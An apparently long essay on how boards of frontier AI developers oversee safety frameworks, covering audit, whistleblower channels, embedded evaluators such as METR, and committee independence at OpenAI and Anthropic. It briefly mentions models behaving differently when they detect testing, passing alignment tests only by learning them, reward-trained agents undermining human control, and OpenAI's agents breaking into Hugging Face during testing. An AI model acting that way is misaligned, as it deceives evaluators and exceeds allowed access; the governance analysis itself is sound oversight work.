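A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether an estimate of catastrophic AI risk is right. Five such years are 95% likely if the annual risk is 1%, and still 77% likely if it is 5%. Directors can set limits on things the company can count, such as how long a filter is out of service or how many known security flaws remain unrepaired after 30 days, but these measure the danger only indirectly, through the state of the company's protections.

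Even when a limit is measurable, managers can change how it is measured. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank's managers had responded to a breach of an interest-rate limit by changing their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there. This lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk. An AI company's board should look carefully at a new definition of a threshold if management proposes it when a model is close to crossing that threshold.

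### Two weeks before a launch

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from many users getting around its safeguards. Its website described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The reasons may have been sound, but a change like this so close to a launch severely tests a board's review rights.

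Suppose a company's framework requires a filter to stop at least 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons. In a test of 1,000 attempts, the new model's filter stops 960. On 1 June, two weeks before launch, management proposes lowering the requirement to 95% and monitoring accounts more closely.

| Date | Weak review rights | Strong review rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | The drafter calls the change a recalibration, so it does not go to the board | Any weakening of a safeguard counts as material; the committee receives the marked-up text, the biosecurity lead's objection and the rejected options |
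| 4 June | The biosecurity lead objects in a memo to the chief executive | An outside reviewer examines the raw results and finds that 32 of the 40 failures used the same trick |
| 8 June | The chief executive approves the change | The committee sends the proposal back and asks how long a repair would take |
| 11 June | Directors have heard nothing | Management estimates three weeks; the committee keeps the 99% rule but allows a release to vetted laboratories until 10 July |
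| 15 June | The model goes on general sale | The vetted laboratories get access |
| Early July | A quarterly summary mentions a "recalibrated" filter | The repaired filter stops 992 of 1,000 attempts, and general sales begin on 6 July |

The first board still has the legal power to restore the old rule in July. By then the weaker filter will have been in use for about three weeks, and the company cannot take back any dangerous answers the filter let through.

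The second board's caution delays general sales by three weeks and might have been unnecessary. If the reviewer had found that the 40 answers contained nothing useful to an attacker and that the stricter filter was blocking many legitimate biologists, the committee would have had good reason to approve the change on 8 June, and the launch could have gone ahead on time.

Management may also have known about the problem in April and waited until refusal would be expensive. A board can make such delays pointless by ruling that changes weakening a safeguard in the 30 days before a launch don't apply to that launch unless the committee votes otherwise.

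## Reporting lines, internal audit and outside checks

The committee that kept the 99% rule could do so because it had seen the biosecurity lead's objection and an outside reviewer's analysis of the raw results. If both had gone to the chief executive first, he could have reduced them to a reassuring sentence. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, sees a general risk that executives may tell directors only what the directors seem to want to hear.

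A board therefore needs at least one source of information that the framework's drafter does not control. Suppose management leaves one serious problem in five out of its reports, and a separate source misses half of such problems. If that source reports directly to the board and its failures are independent of management's, the board misses only one problem in ten. If the source reports to management instead, and management forwards only what it would have reported anyway, the board still misses one in five. Managers also have more reason to report bad news promptly if they expect the directors to hear it from somebody else.

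### Who hears a report and who can dismiss its author

An employee may report her findings to one person while another decides her appointment, pay and dismissal. A head of safety testing might brief the board every month while the chief executive controls her job, her bonus and her team's budget. Directors can question her, but that dependence may make her less candid about findings the chief executive would dislike.

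Anthropic's policy creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer but does not specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Either board could make these decisions itself, or at least require its consent before management removes anyone who judges whether a model is safe enough.

The American bank Wells Fargo shows why this matters. Employees in its retail division, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The division's risk officer reported primarily to the head of the division and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer. In April 2017 the bank's independent directors published a report on what had gone wrong, including what the board had heard.

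| When | What directors heard | How they heard it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2014 | Sales practices were a "noteworthy risk" | From management, after newspaper reports in late 2013 |
| Early 2015 | Corrective action was working | From management |
| May 2015 | The bank had dismissed about 230 employees, as several directors understood it | From a presentation to the risk committee, after Los Angeles had sued the bank |
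| October 2015 | An account that many directors thought played down the problem | From the head of the division |
| September 2016 | The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees | Through settlements with regulators and Los Angeles |

The directors discussed the subject repeatedly in 2015 and 2016, but the figure they remembered from May 2015 was less than a twentieth of the one they learned from the settlements. They had no regular source outside management that would have corrected the figure.

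The directors who wrote the report were investigating their own bank, and it suited them to blame management. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve criticized the board's oversight. Still, the risk officer's superior was the person with the most to lose if the officer reported frankly, and this account of the reporting lines does not depend much on who deserved the blame.

A single scandal can't show whether strong risk officers generally make companies safer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked for a pattern across more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They measured the strength and independence of each bank's risk management with an index covering whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, how the officer's pay compared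 with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better results and lower tail risk during it. The study measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

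This supports giving risk officers status, but it does not prove that status reduces risk. A board's caution may lead it both to pay its risk officer well and to avoid dangerous loans. The study used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but could not eliminate it because risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. Most of the index measures rank and pay, so it is weak evidence about which reporting line works best. Share prices reflect losses to investors, but the worst harm from an AI model would fall mostly on other people.

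### The three lines model

Large companies often use the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model to divide the work of managing risk. According to Schuett, most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular in finance.

| Line | What these people do | At an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Run the business and manage the risks it creates | Teams that train models and build products |
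| Second | Advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions | Safety, security and compliance staff |
| Third | Check how well everyone else manages risk, and tell the board | Internal auditors |

In one reporting model, the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that estimate. The model has critics, and companies often apply it badly by failing to keep the roles separate. Outside auditors and regulators add further checks.

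An AI safety team is hard to assign to one line because its work varies. It belongs in the second line when it tests a model that another team trained, because it is monitoring their work, but in the first when it builds the filter that blocks dangerous requests, because the filter is part of the product. Many safety teams do both, and some also write the framework that sets the standard for the filter.

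Suppose such a team decides that a filter must stop 95% of dangerous requests, tests it on 400 requests of the team's choosing, and finds that it stops 388, or 97%. The team can honestly report a pass, but the result is meaningful only if the 400 requests resemble what a determined attacker would try. The team already made that judgment when it chose the requests, so it will probably reach the same conclusion if asked to check its own work.

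There is a good case for letting one team do several of these jobs, because few people understand dangerous-capability tests and whoever wrote a threshold knows best what it was meant to catch. Splitting 12 specialists into three groups of four might leave all three groups weak. A safety team can count as independent of the product teams if its leaders do not report to them, but it is not independent of its own framework and tests. Someone else has to examine those, even if the team keeps doing the other jobs.

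Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team partly meets a board's need for an independent source of information. The team tries to show how the company's own methods for keeping models aligned could fail, and Schuett compares its work with tests that internal auditors might carry out. Such a team can challenge management with expertise. To be independent, it would also need direct access to the directors and some protection from the managers whose methods it criticizes.

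### The case for internal auditors

Schuett uses "internal audit" narrowly, to mean a permanent team that evaluates risk management, is independent of senior executives and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. When he wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have such a team, but he relied on public information and acknowledged that some might have one they hadn't disclosed.

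He expects auditors to find weaknesses that the people doing the work would miss or play down. A developer may never have tested for a dangerous ability, so an auditor would examine how it chose its tests and compare them with other companies' tests. Researchers who want to release a model may interpret worrying results too favorably, so an auditor would sit in on their discussions and challenge them. Some tests may mislead everyone because the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Auditors with enough technical skill could check for this themselves.

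Auditors could also check whether staff take the purpose of the safety framework seriously, since staff may be tempted to follow only its wording when a pause would be so costly. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents, because published reports would not reveal this. Auditors could also act as a contact for whistleblowers, because they work inside the company but outside the chain of command and can handle confidential material.

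Schuett concedes that audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example only weakly supports his argument, because Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and a company may still profit from rushing out a model that puts outsiders at risk.

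He also warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, whatever the formal reporting lines. At Wells Fargo, the independent directors found that internal audit's reviews had generally rated the controls on sales practices as effective. The auditors looked at whether procedures for catching misconduct worked and paid less attention to why so many employees were misbehaving. Auditors with the same habit at an AI company might confirm that staff had run every test but never ask why the results kept landing just below the threshold.

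Finally, Schuett admits that internal audit depends on the ability of individual auditors. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and there is still no settled method for auditing AI risk. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. At first, a board might do better with two or three people who can interpret test results than with a large department without that skill.

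More checks can also leave a board worse informed if nobody coordinates them. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive so many separate reports that they lose track, while some risks are not covered by any report. A safety team might test a filter, an outside reviewer might assess the written results, and an auditor might confirm that the tests took place. All three could do their jobs well without anyone checking that the company had switched the filter on for every customer. A similar failure happened at Anthropic, which had an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

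*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division with fewer roles. It makes a named risk owner personally responsible for each risk, has the board oversee senior management's decisions, and sets up an audit function that can challenge those decisions without pressure from colleagues. By that standard, Anthropic's RSO has too many roles, because the same officer approves decisions on models and receives complaints that the company has broken its policy.

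Campos and colleagues also want to give auditors something definite to check. A company would state how much risk it accepts, for example no more than a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then pair measures of danger with measures of protection. If a model solved 60% of a chosen set of hacking tasks, say, its safeguards might have to stop 99% of attempted attacks. If the company could not provide the required protection, it would have to pause development.

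An auditor can check both figures without being an expert on cyberattacks. Anthropic's preferred standard, "a strong argument" that a model is safe, is much harder to audit. But the figures are only as good as the reasoning that links them to the accepted risk. That reasoning rests on expert estimates, so an auditor could confirm that a company met every figure and still not know whether 99% was enough.

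### Reports from staff

Employees often notice problems before auditors do. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report of a possible breach of its policy. The choices include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and they must include a director if the report concerns the RSO's conduct. The company promises to investigate each report promptly, record what it finds, and protect the employee from retaliation.

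The company tells the board about a report before the next quarterly update only if it finds that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Whoever investigates therefore decides how soon the directors hear. Suppose an engineer reports on 5 January that her team skipped a required test, and the investigator confirms this but considers it minor. The company could release the model on 12 January, and the directors might first read about the skipped test at the end of March.

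The alternative recipients may not help with a complaint about the chief executive, because an executive who does not report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive, and the RSO may too. Anthropic could close this gap by extending its existing rule for the RSO to the chief executive. It could also send every report to the chair of the board's safety and risk committee on the day it arrives, removing the employee's name on request.

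Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A manager who suppresses a complaint therefore risks having the employee publish it after leaving. Publication is a poor substitute for an internal report to the board, because the model may already be in use by then.

A quarter without any reports is hard to interpret, because staff may have followed the policy or may not trust the channel. Directors could ask how many employees know the channel exists, how long investigations take, and what happened to the last few people who used it.

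Other developers offer their directors less, at least in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees raise concerns through a general company policy and commits the company to investigating them, but it sets no timetable for telling the board. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly listed, so American law requires their audit committees to have a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. That channel was designed to catch fraud and need not cover a complaint that a test for biological risks was skipped. The anonymous channel and quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires fill much of the gap for all these companies.

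Alphabet and Meta have one advantage over younger companies because they already have audit committees and internal auditors. They could add their AI safety frameworks to the auditors' yearly plan without creating a new department. But the auditors may lack the necessary skills, since, as Schuett notes, internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance.

### A yearly review of procedure

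The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's procedures each year could check whether the company published its Risk Reports on time, whether the chief executive and the RSO sent them to the board, and whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted text. The review would not normally show whether a Risk Report was right. The policy also does not require the company to give the firm's findings to the directors.

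Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy shows how much this leaves out. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that, besides running one round of tests late and replacing some tests, it had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One such technique, best-of-N, gives the model several attempts and keeps the best answer. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. A test that allows only one attempt would greatly understate what a patient attacker could do with that model.

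A reviewer who checks only procedure would easily spot a test that was three days late. The missing evaluation technique matters more to safety, but a reviewer would need to know how evaluations go wrong to find it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. To test that judgment, a board would need a reviewer who checks more than procedure.

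### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

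Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of how Anthropic's models are built.

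The pledge, as Gyges quotes it, does not specify who should receive the evaluators' incident reports. In practice, METR will publish its assessments, so its main audience is the public. Anthropic cannot veto the assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. These terms are better than those for METR's review of the August Risk Report, which, METR disclosed, let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

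Directors who relied on publication would get only the redacted version, perhaps after a decision. The White House Accord has a better approach, in which a board committee is supposed to receive reports from outside evaluators. Anthropic's committee could ask METR for its unredacted findings as soon as they are ready, and meet its team without managers present.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval.

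Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The table shows where the comparison breaks down.

| Checker | Who receives the findings | Who can end the arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident bank examiner | The regulator | The regulator |
| METR's team at Anthropic | The public, after any redactions | Anthropic or METR |
| SecureBio | Anthropic, and the public if Anthropic agrees | Anthropic or SecureBio |
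| Yearly reviewer of procedure | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses whom to commission |

Bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. He quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

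Anthropic's policy partly addresses this objection. Reviewers of its Risk Reports, and their superiors, may not have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at Anthropic. The rule does not cover friendship or a shared office, and the policy predates the embedded team. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but the relationship has not yet been tested by a finding that would stop a release.

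Another reason for caution is a Reuters report, carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes for continued access has a reason to be tactful.

Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything. That matters less if the directors can stop the company, because an evaluator who reports to them needs only access, competence and the freedom to be blunt. A board could protect that freedom by barring management from ending or narrowing an evaluator's access without the consent of the board's safety committee. METR would still depend on Anthropic, but no longer on the managers whose work it examines.

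Even a fully independent evaluator needs claims it can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing and verification has moved faster than the science. Companies do not yet make structured, standard safety claims that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to pass them in training.

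For now, a board can expect firm answers from its evaluators on matters of fact, such as whether staff ran a test, a filter was working, or management left an incident out of its report. It should expect informed people to disagree about how likely a model is to escape control. Directors who hear only one estimate should ask METR, the safety team and the RSO for theirs separately, before the three can agree on a common figure.

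## Who sits on the committee and who controls the company

Three separate estimates of a danger are of little use to directors who are not free to act on the most worrying one. Their freedom to act depends partly on who chose them, who can remove them, and what else they could lose.

### Independent of whom

Companies usually call a director independent if she does not work for them. On a committee that oversees AI safety, it also matters whether she gains when the company grows and whether she helped create what the committee reviews. A director can be independent in one of these ways but not in the others.

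Sam Altman said for years that he held no shares in OpenAI, so he had less in common with its investors than most chief executives do. He still could not review management impartially, because he led it. The holder of the board seat that Anthropic created for its investors in 2023 does not work for the chief executive, but owes the seat to people who want a return. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2026, is not one of the company's managers. But according to the OpenAI Foundation, he previously led alignment research at OpenAI and did foundational work on training models with people's judgments of their answers. If the committee asks how well such training controls a model, he will be assessing methods that grew out of his own work.

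Directors whose companies are OpenAI customers are a harder case. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of both the foundation and the company in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. A customer may well want safe models, but it may also want powerful ones early. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, most of the company's directors must be independent. The company's own board decides whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgment.

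It is hard to find committee members who are both expert and independent, because few people can judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was any good, and many of them learned how at an AI developer. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so he has held oversight roles at two rival companies. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, has no such history, but he needs someone to explain the tests to him.

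A ban on directors with past ties would exclude many of the people best able to tell when a report is evasive. Current ties are more worrying, because a researcher who left a company five years ago does not risk her salary by criticizing it. Despite his past work, Christiano warned in his statement on joining the board that a method now used, training AI agents to maximize reward, might lead them to undermine human control.

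A board can also choose directors for their independence and hire experts to help them. OpenAI Group, the operating company, must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides how much that is if the two disagree. Yet in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Relying on staff borrowed from the company would also be a weakness, because they would expect to return to working for the managers they had examined.

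### From advisers to a committee with powers

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had little independence from management when OpenAI formed it in May 2024. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024), so six of the nine worked for the company. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) described Altman as leading a replacement for the safety team he had dismantled weeks before, although Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee.

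Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. In September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC an oversight committee with Kolter as chair, and Altman left the committee. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists most of them. The SSC remains a committee of the foundation. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and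 security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The SSC can also require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. If management sets a threshold too high when drafting the framework, the committee can therefore still stop the release without first amending the framework.

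Under the California agreement, a contract between the foundation and the company will also give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This may be stronger than anything in OpenAI's published frameworks, which give directors no vote. Changing a safety framework is arguably such an action, so the contract might require the committee's consent to amendments. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and "effective" could mean that no action goes ahead until the committee agrees, or only that the committee can block an action.

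Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as "safety and security", and asks whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The SSC's express power to halt OpenAI's work covers only releases. Its general authority extends to how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably demand changes to training or internal tests too. The agreements would be clearer if they said so, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

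Some evidence suggests that the committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His account shows that the committee can affect a release date, but not what the committee was worried about or whether management had wanted to go ahead immediately.

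The foundation's board can still reduce the SSC's authority. It must tell California's attorney general before making any material change, but the agreement does not let him veto one. His other protections are that neither side can end the agreement alone, that a San Francisco court hears disputes under it, and that the company must send him the contract that the public cannot see.

### Christiano's seat

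Christiano has a vote on the foundation's board and on the SSC, and attends meetings of OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. He also kept his job as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal prevents him from judging OpenAI or its rivals for the government while he helps to govern OpenAI, but it deprives the government of an unusually well-qualified evaluator.

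In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and called these figures subjective. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

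Somebody with those beliefs has strong reasons to oppose a dangerous release. He may also have strong reasons to stay after losing an argument, because he could expect to do more good by being there for the next one. Management might learn that it can overrule him without losing him. He could strengthen his position by deciding in advance what would make him resign and telling his colleagues.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

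After Christiano's appointment, nine of the foundation's eleven directors, including Altman and Taylor, also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Christiano. In an article carried by Mint in February 2026, a scholar of nonprofit governance said it was hard to see how directors on both boards could oversee themselves.

The foundation has nearly complete formal power over the company. It owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, but its special shares let it appoint all of the company's directors and remove any of them. If eleven foundation directors vote and a simple majority decides, removing a company director would take six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four colleagues who also sit on the company's board and might have helped make the decision in question.

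The overlap is less harmful than it looks in one respect, because a director must put the mission first on safety matters on both boards. She also knows more about the business than an outsider would. But she might approve a budget in March that depends on a model launching in June. If the SSC then wants in May to delay the launch, she must ignore the lost revenue, but that duty does not remove her reluctance to admit that she approved a bad plan.

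OpenAI promised annual training for directors who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, covering their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors how to be loyal to the foundation. Appointing a few more directors who sit only on the foundation's board would do more for its independence than the training does.

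OpenAI agreed that by late October 2026 its nonprofit would have a second director, besides Kolter, who is not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of this promise, which requires at least two such directors. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Read strictly, that required someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the company's board. California's attorney general may not insist on this, since a newcomer is at least as independent.

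Even directors who serve only the foundation share some of investors' concerns. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a halted release cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose nearly $20 billion that it might have spent on curing diseases. The directors would not lose money themselves, but they could honestly believe that the loss harmed the mission.

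### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

At Anthropic, a body separate from the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses most directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first group in 2023, and the trustees elect their successors. A single Class T share, which carries no right to profits, lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors. By mid-2025 they had selected two of Anthropic's five directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Under the share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the trust elects directors to a majority of the authorized seats.

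The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to find directors willing to do it, or replace those who refuse. This gives the trust influence over the company's direction but makes it a poor defence against a bad release that is only days away. For such decisions, the trust depends on having already chosen directors who will ask the right questions.

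Seven Anthropic co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one Class F share held by their company, Founder LLC. Ordinary shareholders will have the rest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot decide alone. If a simple majority decides, four of the seven can determine the result.

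The founders' voting share applies to the election of every director the trust does not choose, so public shareholders cannot elect anyone whom both the trust and the founders oppose. This protects the board from investors who want faster releases, but it also prevents outside investors who think the company reckless from voting its directors out. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the company's warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

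When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, because the design was an experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. If so, those who can overrule it include the managers whom the trust's directors supervise. Each founder also holds more than 240 million shares, so the founders as a group are not independent of either management or investors.

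There is a case for some way to override the trustees, since five people who pick their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric. Giving that power to founders and employees is harder to defend on safety grounds, because they would have more to gain from weakening the trust than a court or a public official would.

Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq's listing rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and do not require it to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its power to elect directors has allowed a senior manager to help pick candidates for the board. Members of the audit committee must still be independent.

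OpenAI may face a similar question if it goes public. The foundation can appoint directors as long as it holds its special shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change that would end this right. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the right and the SSC's contract would remain in force after a listing.

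### Founders who can replace the board

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in the same way. Elon Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*) and has long held most of SpaceX's votes.

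| Company | Who chooses the directors | Can the chief executive replace them alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group | The foundation's board | No; Altman is one of its eleven members |
| Anthropic | The LTBT for a majority; the founders' votes decide the rest | No; Dario Amodei is one of seven founders |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | No; Sundar Pichai does not control the votes |
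| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders, with Musk holding most votes | Yes |

The last two rows suggest an argument against safety committees at Meta and SpaceX:

1. A committee is independent of a person only if he cannot remove its members for opposing him.
2. Zuckerberg and Musk can each remove the directors of their companies.
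3. So no committee of either board is independent of its chief executive.

The second premise is broadly right, so defenders of such committees have to dispute the first. They can argue that removing a director can hurt the company. An American listed company must report a director's departure within four business days, and if she resigned over a known disagreement, it must describe the disagreement. A public resignation over safety could alarm regulators, customers and the company's own engineers. Directors also owe their legal duty to the company, regardless of who elected them, and a court would not accept fear of losing a seat as an excuse for ignoring a danger. Many directors also have money and reputations from elsewhere, so they may care more about avoiding blame for a disaster than about keeping the seat.

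These replies show that the first premise is too strict, because a director has some freedom if removing her would have serious consequences for the founder, but they do not show that she has enough. The founder can still remove her if he accepts those consequences, just as DSC's board in *Grimes v. Donald* could still overrule its chief executive if it was willing to pay. The committee would therefore be weakest in the most important disputes. Zuckerberg might accept a two-week delay to avoid a public quarrel, but if a committee demanded a year-long halt that he believed would ruin Meta, he might decide the quarrel was worth it.

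The argument also leaves out how directors are chosen. A founder who picks people inclined to agree with him will rarely need to remove one. The same is true at a company where nobody has a majority, if the chief executive has a large say in who joins the board. The directors of OpenAI's foundation, including Altman, choose their fellow directors.

A company controlled by its founder can still have a better-protected committee. In a 2019 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission got Facebook, now Meta, to form an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee had to choose its members, and only a supermajority could remove them. Similar protections for an AI safety committee would make the second premise false, at least for that committee.

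### The committees that the Accord calls for

Anthropic's safety and risk committee could serve as the independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for, since neither of its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, is a manager at the company. If either were ill or had a conflict of interest, only one director would be left to oversee the controls.

OpenAI could put forward its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to oversee the safety framework. If the SSC does not count because it belongs to the foundation's board, the company could use the audit and risk committee that the California agreement requires it to have, whose members must all be independent directors. The SSC would be the better choice, since it can halt a release and its chair is not on the company's board. If both committees did the work, each might assume the other had read the difficult reports.

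Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced which directors will sit on their committees. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so neither company has promised under the Accord to form a committee.
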